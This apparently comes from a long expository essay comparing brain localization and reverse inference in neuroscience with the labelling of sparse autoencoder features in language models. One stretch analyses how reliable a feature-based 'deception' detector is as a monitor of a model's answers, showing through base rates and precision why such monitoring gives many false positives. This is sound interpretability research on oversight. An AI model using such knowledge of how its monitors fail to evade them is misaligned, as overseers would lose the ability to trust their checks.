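Stimulation had no reported effect at 18 of the 24 face-selective sites, so a site's selectivity was a poor predictor of whether stimulating it would have an effect. Position was a better predictor, since all nine effective sites were at the back. The three effective sites that were not face-selective were beside ones that were, and Schrouff and colleagues think the current probably spread to them. One patient reported that a face's features turned "into a cartoon", but stimulating other face-selective sites only a centimetre away had no reported effect.

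Stimulation can also make people see faces that are not there. Discover's *Facephenes* described this as evidence that activating the area is sufficient for face perception. But the current also affects areas away from the electrode. In a patient described in *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity*, stimulating any of four face-selective regions made distant ones less selective. There is good evidence that part of the fusiform gyrus helps people see faces, but much weaker evidence that it does so alone or does nothing else.

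### The amygdala and fear

The amygdala, a structure deep in each temporal lobe, became known as the brain's fear centre. Much of the human evidence came from a woman known as S.M., who lost both amygdalae to a rare genetic disease. She had trouble recognizing fear in faces, and she reported almost no fear when Justin Feinstein and colleagues exposed her to snakes, spiders, a haunted house and frightening films. *Subregional Shape Alterations in the Amygdala in Patients with Panic Disorder* also describes evidence that a patient with the same damage could not learn to respond to a signal of something unpleasant.

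In 2013 Feinstein's group had S.M. and two other patients with the same damage inhale air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. All three panicked, compared with 3 of 12 healthy volunteers. This was surprising because the amygdala contains neurons that detect carbon dioxide, and *Estrogens, age, and, neonatal stress* cites evidence that activating them with the gas triggers responses associated with fear and panic. The three cases refute the claim that nobody can feel fear without an amygdala, but they do not show what the amygdala normally contributes, and it may even help to inhibit panic.

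Joseph LeDoux's work on rats did much to establish the amygdala as the brain's "fear centre", a label he later rejected. In the experiments, rats that heard a tone before a shock learned to freeze at the tone alone, unless their amygdala was damaged. Researchers called this fear conditioning, though they measured only freezing. LeDoux now prefers "threat conditioning" and reserves "fear" for the conscious feeling, which he thinks depends on other circuits. Others, including Michael Fanselow, still regard the amygdala as central to fear itself. Either way, the experiments established that the amygdala has a role in detecting and responding to threats, but they did not test the claim about experience that the word "fear" adds.

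### Cells for concepts

The most extreme localization claim is that each concept has a single neuron, often called a grandmother cell because it would fire only at the sight or thought of one's grandmother. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from the medial temporal lobes of eight people with epilepsy and found cells that seemed close to this description. One cell fired for different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all for other people. Another fired for photographs and drawings of Halle Berry, and even for her written name. Researchers now call these concept cells.

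The recordings themselves make it very unlikely that each concept has only one cell. The researchers sampled about a thousand units (single cells or small clusters), tested each on roughly 90 pictures, and found about 50 that responded to one person or thing across different images. If $N$ is the number of cells in the region and $k$ is the number that respond to a typical concept, the expected number of matches is about

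$$1{,}000 \times 90 \times \frac{k}{N}$$

The medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons. If each concept had one cell ($k = 1$), the expected number of matches would be about 0.0001. An expected 50 matches requires $k$ to be about half a million cells per concept. This estimate is rough, partly because the researchers chose many pictures to suit each patient, but no plausible correction reduces $k$ to one.

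The recordings also don't show that each cell responds to only one concept. An adult can recognize perhaps 20,000 people and things. A cell that responds to one picture in 90 could respond to more than 200 of them, and the experimenters couldn't tell. In a later test, the Aniston cell also fired for Lisa Kudrow, who starred in the same television series. Concept cells are still remarkable, because a cell that responds to both a face and a written name is responding to something more abstract than appearance.

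### Neural reuse

Michael Anderson's *Neural reuse* (2010) questioned whether even a large brain region has a single function that a task name could describe. Anderson analyzed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments covering eleven kinds of task, including language, reasoning, emotion and movement, and found that a typical region was active in nine of the eleven kinds. Broca's area, for example, is associated with language but is also active when people prepare or imagine movements. Anderson proposed that evolution and learning put existing circuits to new uses, so tasks differ less in which regions they use than in how those regions work together.

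Anderson distinguishes a brain region's working, meaning what it does, from its uses in different tasks. For example, Broca's area might put elements in order, which would help with both speaking and planning an action. The label "speech area" would then describe one of the region's uses rather than its working. But a region in these imaging analyses contains millions of neurons, so it could also be active in many tasks because it contains several specialized groups of neurons close together.

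### Lesions in a microprocessor

Nobody knows the right answer about the brain, so it is hard to tell how misleading these methods are. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried them on the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers understand completely. In a simulation, they disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). Of these transistors, 1,560 were each needed to start all three games, 200 to start two, and 186 to start only one.

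No transistor on the chip is specialized for a game. Each performs a simple step, such as part of an addition. By the usual logic of lesion studies, though, some of these 186 transistors are Donkey Kong transistors, because disabling them stopped Donkey Kong from starting up but left the other two games unharmed. Donkey Kong happened to need their steps, and a fourth game might well have needed them too, so specificity depends on what else the experimenter tests.

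Recording activity was misleading too. Some transistors' activity strongly tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none was directly involved in setting it. Jonas and Kording also approximated the activity of all the transistors as a combination of six components, a technique closer to an SAE. They chose six because it gave the most interpretable results. One component matched the chip's clock and another matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. Labels based on these matches would have been correct but would have explained very little about how the chip computes.

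Brains differ from microprocessors, and Jonas and Kording warn against generalizing too freely from one to the other. Their experiment was also crude, since starting a game involves many operations at once. They suggest that lesions would be far more informative if an experimenter could make the chip repeat a single operation, which is much the same change that Lashley's maze experiments needed.

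### What localization has got right

Many localization claims have survived this kind of scrutiny. The primary visual cortex contains a map of the visual field, and damage to one part of the map causes blindness in the matching part of the field. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both medial temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, known for decades as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events, but he could still learn new motor skills. Surgeons also stimulate the cortex before operating to find areas whose removal would seriously impair the patient.

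Some of the best evidence comes from recording and intervening at the same place. Allison, Ginter and colleagues, in *Face recognition in human extrastriate cortex*, recorded from 24 patients and found small regions with an electrical response to faces but not to cars or butterflies. Stimulating those regions often left people briefly unable to name familiar faces. According to *Intracerebral Electrophysiological Recordings to Understand the Neural Basis of Human Face Recognition*, a few later patients suddenly could not recognize whose face they were seeing. These claims have lasted in large part because they are much narrower than claims about "the seat of language" or "the fear centre".

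### Where the comparison with language models fails

Researchers who study language models have much better access to their subject than neuroscientists. Broca had two damaged brains, and Feinstein had three patients. Language model researchers can read every activation, ablate a feature, restore it and run the same prompt again. The model does not reorganize itself after an injury, and they can change one direction by an exact amount, whereas current applied to a brain spreads to neighbouring tissue. Access alone does not guarantee understanding, since Jonas and Kording had the same access to their chip. But researchers can also write thousands of prompts that differ in a single respect, which comes close to the controlled test that the chip's video games did not provide.

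In another way, features are harder to study than brain regions. The fusiform gyrus is part of the brain whichever method a researcher uses. Researchers may disagree about what a region does, but they can re-examine the same tissue, as Dronkers did with Leborgne's brain more than 140 years after his death. An SAE feature, however, belongs to one dictionary. One "San Francisco" feature became eleven in a larger dictionary for the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

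The face area depends partly on method, because researchers find it by comparing responses to faces and objects, and its edges vary with how they do this. But the comparison selects from tissue that was already there, while training an SAE produces the units themselves. The third frontal convolution existed whether or not Broca was right about what it does. A feature's direction also exists in the activation space, as every direction does, but the model may never use it as a unit, so researchers can be wrong about that as well as about what the feature represents.

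## Does a firing feature show that the concept is at work?

Suppose a feature is a unit that the model uses, and its label fairly describes the texts on which it fires. A researcher who sees a "deception" feature fire during a conversation still has to decide what to conclude. Neuroscientists face the same decision when a brain area becomes active in a scan, and they call inferring a mental process from that activity "reverse inference".

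Poldrack, in *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, quotes a typical press claim that people who disliked the American politician John Edwards felt disgust at pictures of him. The evidence was that the pictures increased activity in the insula, "a brain area associated with negative emotions". But the insula is active in many other situations. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, list studies that found activity in its front part during pain, sustained attention, error monitoring and the processing of speech sounds. So the viewers may have felt disgust or just been paying attention.

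### The form of the argument

In 2006 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, described an "epidemic" of such reasoning and set it out in three steps:

1. In this study, area Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when people were using mental process X.
3. Therefore, people use process X during task A.

The conclusion does not follow, because something other than X may also activate Z. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. The argument would be valid only if Z were active when, and only when, people use X. In one of Poldrack's examples, people could punish partners who had cheated them in an economic game. Effective punishment activated the dorsal striatum, a deep brain structure that also responds to rewards, and the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. Other researchers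 found more activity there in rats nursing their pups than in rats given cocaine, and concluded that nursing is more rewarding. Poldrack wrote that nearly every brain-imaging paper, including his own, used similar inferences.

He did not conclude that the inference is worthless. Scientists often reason from an effect to a possible cause, which the philosopher Charles Peirce called abduction. Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, distinguish weak reverse inference, which picks out a hypothesis worth testing, from strong reverse inference, which gives a reason to accept it. If a "deception" feature fires, reading the conversation more closely is sensible. Reporting that the model deceived someone requires a strong inference, and whether that is justified depends on how probable deception is given that the feature fired.

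### Bayes' theorem and Broca's area

Let $X$ mean that a person is using the process and $A$ that the area is active. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the process given the activity:

$$P(X \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(A \mid X)\,P(X) + P(A \mid \neg X)\,P(\neg X)}$$

$P(X)$ is the prior, the probability of the process before anyone looks at the scan. $P(A \mid X)$ is how often the area is active when people use the process, and $P(A \mid \neg X)$ is how often it is active when they do not. Most imaging experiments measure only $P(A \mid X)$. Poldrack uses the weather to show how $P(A \mid X)$ differs from $P(X \mid A)$. If 20% of days are rainy, 30% are cloudy, and every rainy day is cloudy, then the probability of clouds on a rainy day is 100%, but the probability of rain on a cloudy day is $0.2 / 0.3$, or 67%.

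The same theorem is easier to use with odds:

$$\frac{P(X \mid A)}{P(\neg X \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid X)}{P(A \mid \neg X)} \times \frac{P(X)}{P(\neg X)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the Bayes factor. It measures how selective the area is and determines how far the activity should move us from the prior odds.

Poldrack estimated this factor for inferring language processing from activity in Broca's area. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, and counted the comparisons that reported activity within a 20 mm cube in that area.

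| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 19% of the language comparisons and 8.5% of the others, which gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3. If a comparison were equally likely to involve language or not, activity in the area would raise the probability that it did from 50% to 69%. Under a common convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong.

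Even odds are also too high a prior, because researchers mostly use reverse inference when their task does not directly involve the process in question. In BrainMap, 27% of comparisons concerned language. Of the 365 comparisons that activated the area, 45% concerned language, so guessing "language" from the activity would have been wrong more often than right.

Smaller regions gave stronger evidence, with a Bayes factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide and 1.7 for one 40 mm wide. Broca's area, as researchers often define it, has about the volume of a 28 mm cube. The advantage of smaller regions is encouraging for features, which can respond to much narrower things than a region containing millions of neurons does. But the database sorted experiments only into broad categories such as language and memory, so it could not show whether Broca's area was more selective for a narrower process.

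### Replies to Poldrack

One reply is to restrict the inference to a known task. Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, calculated how likely the process is when the area is active and people are doing a given task. Activity that means little in general might be good evidence that someone is recognizing letter patterns if they are reading, because reading rules out many of the other things that activate the area. Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted the analysis but objected that researchers usually use reverse inference in tasks where they don't know what to expect. A company that monitors a chatbot doesn't know what to expect either, because its users choose the tasks.

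The philosopher Edouard Machery proposed that researchers drop the prior and compare how probable the activity is under two specific hypotheses. If an area were active in 40% of memory tasks and 10% of attention tasks, activity would favour memory over attention by four to one, regardless of how common either task is. The comparison also avoids $P(A \mid \neg X)$, which is hard to estimate because it averages over everything else a person might be doing. But the conclusion is more limited, because the activity could favour memory over attention while some third process was more probable than both.

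In *Two Kinds of Reverse Inference in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Del Pinal and Nathan also treat reverse inference as a way of choosing between competing psychological hypotheses, and point out that inference from the location of activity is only one kind. Their example of location-based inference involves mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. Some researchers take activity in areas with such neurons as evidence that people understand others by simulating what they do.

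Researchers can also infer what a person is doing from the pattern of activity across the whole brain, which is called decoding. Poldrack and Yarkoni describe a classifier, trained on other people's scans, that identified which of eight tasks a person was doing with more than 80% accuracy. A later classifier chose among 26 kinds of task comparison and was right more than half the time. These are good results, but choosing from a fixed list of candidates makes the problem much easier. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* adds that there is little evidence that highly accurate classifiers of this kind work at new research sites or with new experimental designs.

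Even a very accurate decoder would not show that the activity it decodes implements the process in question. In *What Decoding Can't Do*, Weiskopf (2021) distinguishes activity that reliably indicates a process from activity that implements it, and argues that in many decoding studies, researchers provide evidence that activity indicates a process and then claim that it implements it. Fever, for example, is a useful sign of infection but is not the infection itself. The probabilities below, for both features and brain areas, measure only how reliably the activity indicates the process.

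### The anterior cingulate and pain

Neurosynth, a database that Yarkoni, Poldrack and others introduced in 2011, is the most ambitious attempt to make reverse inference rigorous. Its software extracts the locations of brain activity from published papers, along with the words each paper uses often. By 2015 it covered more than 10,000 studies. A researcher can pick any point in the brain and see which words are more common in studies that found activity there. The words stand in for mental processes, so a paper that often uses the word "pain" counts as a study of pain.

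Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, applied Neurosynth to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), a strip of cortex in the middle of the brain. Researchers had proposed that it handles pain, deliberate control, conflict between possible responses, or the detection of anything important. Lieberman and Eisenberger agreed that all of these activate the dACC, but this alone doesn't show which proposal is right. They then looked for associations from activity to words at eight evenly spaced points. Pain had a significant association at seven points, conflict at one, and the other two candidates at none. They concluded that pain was the best psychological description of what the dACC does.

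Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, rejected this conclusion in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* (2015). Lieberman and Eisenberger had ranked the candidates by Z-score, which measures how confident we can be that an association exists, not how strong it is. A trial of a drug in 3,000 people can give a more significant result than a trial of psychotherapy in 100 people, even if the psychotherapy works better. When Yarkoni ranked words by strength of association instead, a word other than "pain" came first at most locations in the dACC.

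The more basic problem was the base rate. Neurosynth's website calculated every probability as if half of all studies used the word in question, so that rare and common words would be easy to compare. Lieberman and Eisenberger knew this, and warned that a value of 0.82 did not mean an 82% chance. But "pain" appears in only about 3.5% of the studies, as Yarkoni explained in a second reply, *Still not selective* (2015). We can correct for this with the odds formula. A probability of 85% at even odds implies a Bayes factor of $0.85 / 0.15 \approx 5.7$. With a prior of 3.5%, the result is

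$$5.7 \times \frac{0.035}{0.965} \approx 0.21$$

These odds correspond to a probability of about 17%. In most of the dACC, the probability was 10% or less. The word "motor", which appears in about 18% of studies, was more probable than "pain" throughout the dACC, although "motor" had lower Z-scores than "pain" in most of the region.

A manual check gave a similar result. For *Pain in the ACC?*, by Wager, Atlas and colleagues, members of Wager's laboratory read the titles and abstracts of 240 studies that had found activity close to one of the supposedly pain-selective points. Only 12% of the studies were about pain. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* reports that 19% were about attention, 12% each about emotion and memory, and 8% about language.

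Lieberman and Eisenberger responded that by "selective" they had meant only that pain activates the dACC more reliably than the three rival processes do. Yarkoni replied that this is not what people ordinarily mean by the word. The data support an association between the dACC and pain, which Yarkoni never disputed, but they don't justify concluding from dACC activity that a person is probably in pain.

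The 3.5% prior also doesn't suit every purpose, because it reflects how often researchers study pain rather than how often people feel it. Yarkoni says it may be far off. Before anyone looks at the scan, pain is likely if a volunteer has one hand in ice water and very unlikely if the volunteer is looking at photographs. In both cases the prior will usually matter more than the brain activity.

### Precision and recall

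The same formula applies to features. Let $F$ mean that a feature fires on a text and $C$ that its label is true of the text. Two standard measures describe how well the label and the firing match:

$$\text{precision} = P(C \mid F) \qquad \text{recall} = P(F \mid C)$$

Precision is the fraction of firings for which the label is correct. Recall is the fraction of cases of the concept on which the feature fires. We also need the false-positive rate, $P(F \mid \neg C)$, which is how often the feature fires when the concept is absent. If $r$ is the recall, $f$ the false-positive rate and $\pi$ the base rate of the concept, then Bayes' theorem becomes

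$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1 - \pi)}$$

A hypothetical feature fires on 90% of a model's deceptive answers and 1% of its honest ones. The table gives the expected counts for 100,000 answers when deception is rare and when it is common.

| | 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive | 1 answer in 10 is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 100 | 10,000 |
| Firings on deceptive answers | 90 | 9,000 |
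| Honest answers | 99,900 | 90,000 |
| Firings on honest answers | 999 | 900 |
| Precision | 8% | 91% |

About 8% of firings coincide with deception when deception is rare, and about 91% do when it is common. The Bayes factor is 90 in both cases. This is about 40 times as large as the factor for Broca's area and far above the usual threshold for strong evidence, but most firings are still false positives when the base rate is 1 in 1,000. For half of the firings to be correct at that base rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%, and for 90% to be correct, it would have to fall to about 0.01%.

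Testing this feature on equal numbers of deceptive and honest answers would give a precision of 99%. That figure would be accurate for the test but as misleading in ordinary use as Neurosynth's even odds.

A precision of 8% can still be useful. Someone who read the 1,089 answers on which the feature fired would find 90 of the 100 deceptive ones without reading the other 98,911. Weak reverse inference is good for this kind of screening, but the precision is far too low to justify accusing the model of deception in any particular answer.

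The calculation for common deception also assumes that the false-positive rate stays at 1%, which it may not. A model might deceive in a tenth of its answers because it is playing a game that rewards bluffing, and its honest answers would then probably mention lies and tricks more often than usual. If the feature fired on 10% of those honest answers, its precision would be 50% instead of 91%. Hutzler's restriction to a known task therefore helps only if researchers measure both rates again within that task.

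The results also depend on whether $C$ means text about deception or deception by the model. Suppose a feature fires on every answer that is deceptive or discusses deception, and on no others. If 2% of honest answers discuss deception, perhaps because users ask about fraud or the plots of novels, then $f = 0.02$. If 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive, less than 5% of the answers on which the feature fires would be deceptive, so it would be a poor lie detector even though it detects the subject of deception perfectly.

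### Why the strongest examples are not enough

A feature's label is usually based on the examples where it fires most strongly, which don't show its false-positive rate or recall. Suppose two features fire most strongly on the same twenty passages, all about deception. The first fires on 90% of passages about deception and 1% of other passages, so its firing is evidence for deception. The second fires on 5% of passages about deception and, weakly, on 20% of other passages, so its firing is evidence against deception. An explainer model shown only the top examples would have no basis for labeling the two features differently.

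A list of a feature's strongest firings can't give us the false-positive rate, which is the share of passages without the concept on which the feature fires. The list leaves out weaker firings, where mistakes are likely to be more common, and doesn't show how many passages without the concept the researchers searched. It can't give us recall either, because recall depends on the cases where the concept is present but the feature doesn't fire, and a list of firings contains none of them.

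Adding silent passages to the test solves the problem only if the researcher accounts for how rarely the feature fires. For example, if a concept appears in 1,000 of 100,000 passages, and a feature fires on 100 of those and on nothing else, the feature's recall is 10%. Suppose a researcher tests the label on the 100 passages where the feature fires and 100 random passages where it does not. The concept is present in all 100 firing passages but in only about one of the silent ones, because the 900 missed cases are spread over 99,900 silent passages. The feature therefore appears to catch about 99% of cases. To estimate recall correctly, the researcher has to give each silent passage in the sample a weight of 999, the number of silent passages it represents.

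Precision and recall also depend on the threshold above which a feature counts as firing. Suppose that at a higher threshold, the "deception" feature from the table fired on only 50% of deceptive answers but also on only 0.01% of honest ones. With 1 answer in 1,000 deceptive, its precision would rise from 8% to 83%, but it would miss half of the deceptive answers. A feature is most precise when it fires most strongly, so a label based on its strongest examples may not hold when it fires at ordinary strength.

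### What full access makes measurable

Researchers who study language models can measure much of what Poldrack had to estimate from published papers. Poldrack and Yarkoni attribute the difficulty of reverse inference largely to practical limits, because no single imaging study can include enough tasks to show that an area is selective. Combining thousands of studies helps, but the results then also depend on researchers' choices about what to study and which words to use. In a language model, researchers can find the overall rate of firing, $P(F)$, by counting, and they can collect as many texts without the concept as they like.

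Precision is fairly easy to estimate from a random sample of a feature's firings, since someone only has to check whether the label is correct for each. Showing that the false-positive rate is very low takes more work. If a feature fires on none of $n$ honest answers, we can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 honest answers with no firings. Recall is harder to measure for rare concepts. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, a random sample of 100,000 would contain only about 100 deceptive answers, and someone would have to find them without relying on the feature. Researchers can instead measure recall on deceptive examples they write themselves, but these may differ from the deception that a model produces unprompted.

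Full access also makes it easy to search too widely. Someone who looks through millions of features for one that matches a few dozen examples may find a match by chance. Similarly, researchers once found apparent signs of social emotion in the brain of a dead salmon, a result that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) uses as a warning. The remedy is to choose the feature on one set of texts and measure its precision and recall on another.

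A record of activations also does not show whether the concept was present in each case. A reader can usually tell whether a passage mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, but identifying deception requires someone to define it and then judge whether the model met that definition each time, which may depend on why it gave a false answer. Estimating a concept's base rate in ordinary use requires labeling a sample of real conversations in the same way. Without that base rate, we cannot calculate how likely the concept is to be present when the feature fires, even if we know the feature's recall and false-positive rate exactly.

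## Do labels predict when features fire?

Reverse inference from a label depends on how well the label predicts where its feature fires, including on text that wasn't used to write the label. Researchers had reason to doubt such predictions before they applied SAEs to language models. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues studied neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google, and reported that a neuron can appear to encode a concept that it does not encode. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly in one collection of text suggested one concept, while the top sentences from another collection suggested a different one. Méloux and colleagues list this kind of mistaken interpretation among the field's false discoveries.

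In 2023, Huang and colleagues checked explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in a version of GPT-2. They tested whether each neuron fired on all the text its explanation described and on nothing else. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates.

### Near misses

A label can get a high score because the test is easy. A typical test mixes passages on which the feature fires with random passages on which it is silent. Suppose a feature fires only on the phrase "cup of coffee" and its label is "coffee". The label is too broad, but a silent passage can reveal this only if it mentions coffee. If one silent passage in 1,000 does, the chance that a random sample of 50 contains at least one is

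$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.05$$

So about 19 times out of 20, the label would get a perfect score.

EleutherAI, a research group that develops automatic labelling software, therefore regards random counterexamples as a weak test of precision and instead uses passages that activate features with similar directions. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) also uses near misses, which are sentences that closely resemble the ones that activate a feature but don't activate it themselves. These sentences were better at exposing false labels. Existing methods tended to produce labels that were too broad and to miss that some features have several unrelated triggers. The labels improved when the explainer model could list separate components and revise its answer over several rounds.

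### Coffee, coffins and cups of poison

Ronge and colleagues examined where individual labels are right and wrong by trying to reproduce Anthropic's results in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They used a published SAE for each of the model's 32 layers. Each SAE had about 32,000 features, with labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

They first tested a feature in layer 18 with the label "mentions of coffee and related terms", and it behaved as its label predicted. It fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activation rose steadily across four sets of sentences, from ones about physics or beetles to ones about cappuccino. Steering also fitted the label. Llama normally continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but turning the feature up changed the answer to coffee.

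Other labels failed simple checks. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" also fired on "coffin", because it responds to the token "coff". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, Llama wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The steering result was consistent with the feature's firing, so only the label was wrong. Similarly, a "Morocco" feature fired on "morsel" and "morals". A feature for "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" fired just as readily on a photographer's exposure settings.

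A label can also miss the context that a feature needs to fire. One feature in layer 18, labelled as references to drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", did not fire on the word "coffee" alone. It fired after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison".

That feature is one of five in layer 18 whose labels mention coffee. To see whether the labels distinguish them, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit each label, such as "Pinot Noir" for the drinks feature and "WiFi" for the one about cafés. They measured all five features on every term and rescaled the results to make them comparable. For each set of ten terms, the table shows the total for the feature whose label matched and which feature had the highest total.

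| Terms chosen to fit the label | Matching feature | Most active feature |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | Coffee-related experiences (3.38) |
| Coffee and related terms | 2.02 | Coffee and related terms (2.02) |
| Coffee-related experiences | 0.86 | Cafés and coffee culture (1.81) |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 4.18 | Cafés and coffee culture (4.18) |
| Coffee's cultural significance | 1.09 | Coffee and related terms (4.16) |

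The matching feature was the most active for only two of the five sets, so someone looking for the feature for coffee's cultural significance could not rely on the labels to find it. However, the test put the drinks feature at a disadvantage by using isolated terms, because that feature fires only when a phrase like "cup of" comes before the term.

Some features fired on almost every token. One labelled as discussions of climate change fired on 96.67% of tokens. Even if 1% of tokens came from such discussions, the label would be correct for at most about 1% of firings. Other features activated most strongly on the marker that opens every text, which their labels did not mention. One labelled "monetary values and financial information" had an activation of 156 there. The well-behaved coffee feature, by contrast, responded about as strongly to the marker as to coffee words.

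Steering was also fragile. When asked for its favourite sport, Llama switched from baseball to soccer with a tennis feature at strength 1, and named tennis only at strength 2. A feature for the effects of coffee on health produced coffee at strength 5 and "a simple cup of hot tea" at strength 6, and the grammar had begun to break down by strength 8. A feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed Llama's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at all three strengths tested. These comparisons chose words with some randomness but used a fixed random seed, so results such as the soccer answer might disappear with another seed.

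Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and say that they lacked the resources for a representative sample. Their study shows that a widely used set of features has serious labelling errors, but not how common those errors are. It also can't show that Anthropic's own labels have the same faults, since the model, the SAEs and the labelling model were all different.

### Do "reasoning" features track reasoning?

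In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a more ambitious kind of label on a larger scale. Several earlier studies had looked for reasoning features by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions and ordinary text. But step-by-step solutions contain words such as "wait" and "therefore" unusually often, so a feature that responds only to those words would pass the comparison.

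The researchers first repeated this selection in six open models. They took each feature's highest activation in each 64-token excerpt and ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, a standard measure of how far apart two groups are:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_R - \bar{a}_N}{s}$$

Here $\bar{a}_R$ and $\bar{a}_N$ are the feature's average activations on reasoning and non-reasoning excerpts, and $s$ is the typical spread within each group. They kept the top 100 features for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In the main results, these features' average $d$ ranged from about 0.7 to 1.0, so the features did separate the two kinds of text.

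Next, the researchers found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. This raised activation for 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. A feature counted if the effect reached $d = 0.2$, a low threshold. If activations follow bell curves with equal spread, an effect of that size means an excerpt with inserted tokens activates the feature more strongly than an unaltered one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for no effect. The researchers also tried several ways of inserting tokens and counted the one with the largest effect. At the stricter threshold of $d = 0.8$, the equivalent of 71%, the main results still include 23% to 66% of the features.

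A feature that did represent reasoning might also respond somewhat to "therefore", because the word is evidence that reasoning is under way. The last test separates reasoning from its usual wording. For each feature that passed the inserted-token test, or a sample of 20 if more than 20 passed, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the feature responded to and wrote two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that should activate the feature, such as a chatty complaint about a noisy coffee machine. The other was a paraphrase of a reasoning passage that kept the logic but changed the style. Text without reasoning counted as a false positive if activation reached half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning passages, and a paraphrase counted as a miss if activation stayed below a twentieth of it. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

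None of the 248 features passed. Gemini classified 236 of them, with high confidence, as responding to something other than reasoning. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a textbook problem.

This is strong evidence against those labels, because the features stopped firing on paraphrases that preserved what the label named. The total of zero is harder to interpret, because ten rounds of deliberate search might turn up a few misfires for almost any feature, including the Golden Gate Bridge one. We would want to know how features with uncontroversial labels do on the same test. The researchers also limit their conclusion to single features chosen in this way. A model could represent reasoning across many features, and all of these tests would miss it.

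They offer a mathematical reason to expect such failures. Suppose the activation on a reasoning passage has two parts. One is a cue of size $a$ that always lies in the same direction, such as the trace left by "wait". The other has a typical size $b$ but varies from passage to passage, spread evenly over $n$ further directions. Even if the dictionary contains every one of these directions, the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ reduces the activation along each of them by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller to zero. The expected squared length that survives from the varying part is at most

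$$b^2\,\frac{2\,\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. Take $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $n = 900$. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.9 and keeps 81% of its squared length. The varying part has a typical value of only 1/30 in each direction, well below the cutoff of 0.1, and since $u = 3$, it keeps less than 0.3%. An SAE could therefore retain the word "wait" and lose nearly everything else about the reasoning. This model is much simpler than a real SAE, whose training also chooses the directions, but it explains why a feature that accompanies reasoning might be easier to find than one that represents it.

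Ma and colleagues also steered with three of the top features in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. None of them improved the model's accuracy on competition mathematics or graduate-level science questions, and one cut the science score from 37.9% to 13.6%. The drop doesn't show that this feature carries out reasoning, since steering a model strongly in an irrelevant direction can also lower its accuracy.

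### Labels where there is nothing to find

In a famous 2009 neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels whose activity appeared to track the task, although there was no real effect to find. The researchers had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. With 50,000 voxels and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm in each, we should expect about 50 false alarms.

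Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with a version of BERT whose weights were random. When they ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, several of the main patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive. A simple classifier trained on the activations could also predict this better than chance for sentences it hadn't seen. Unlike the salmon's brain, which contained no information about the photographs, a random network's activations contain information about the words it receives, and words such as "awful" reveal a reviewer's opinion.

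In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAE labels have the same problem. They trained SAEs on open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 features from each SAE and to perform the fuzzing test, which measures whether a label picks out the tokens on which its feature fires.

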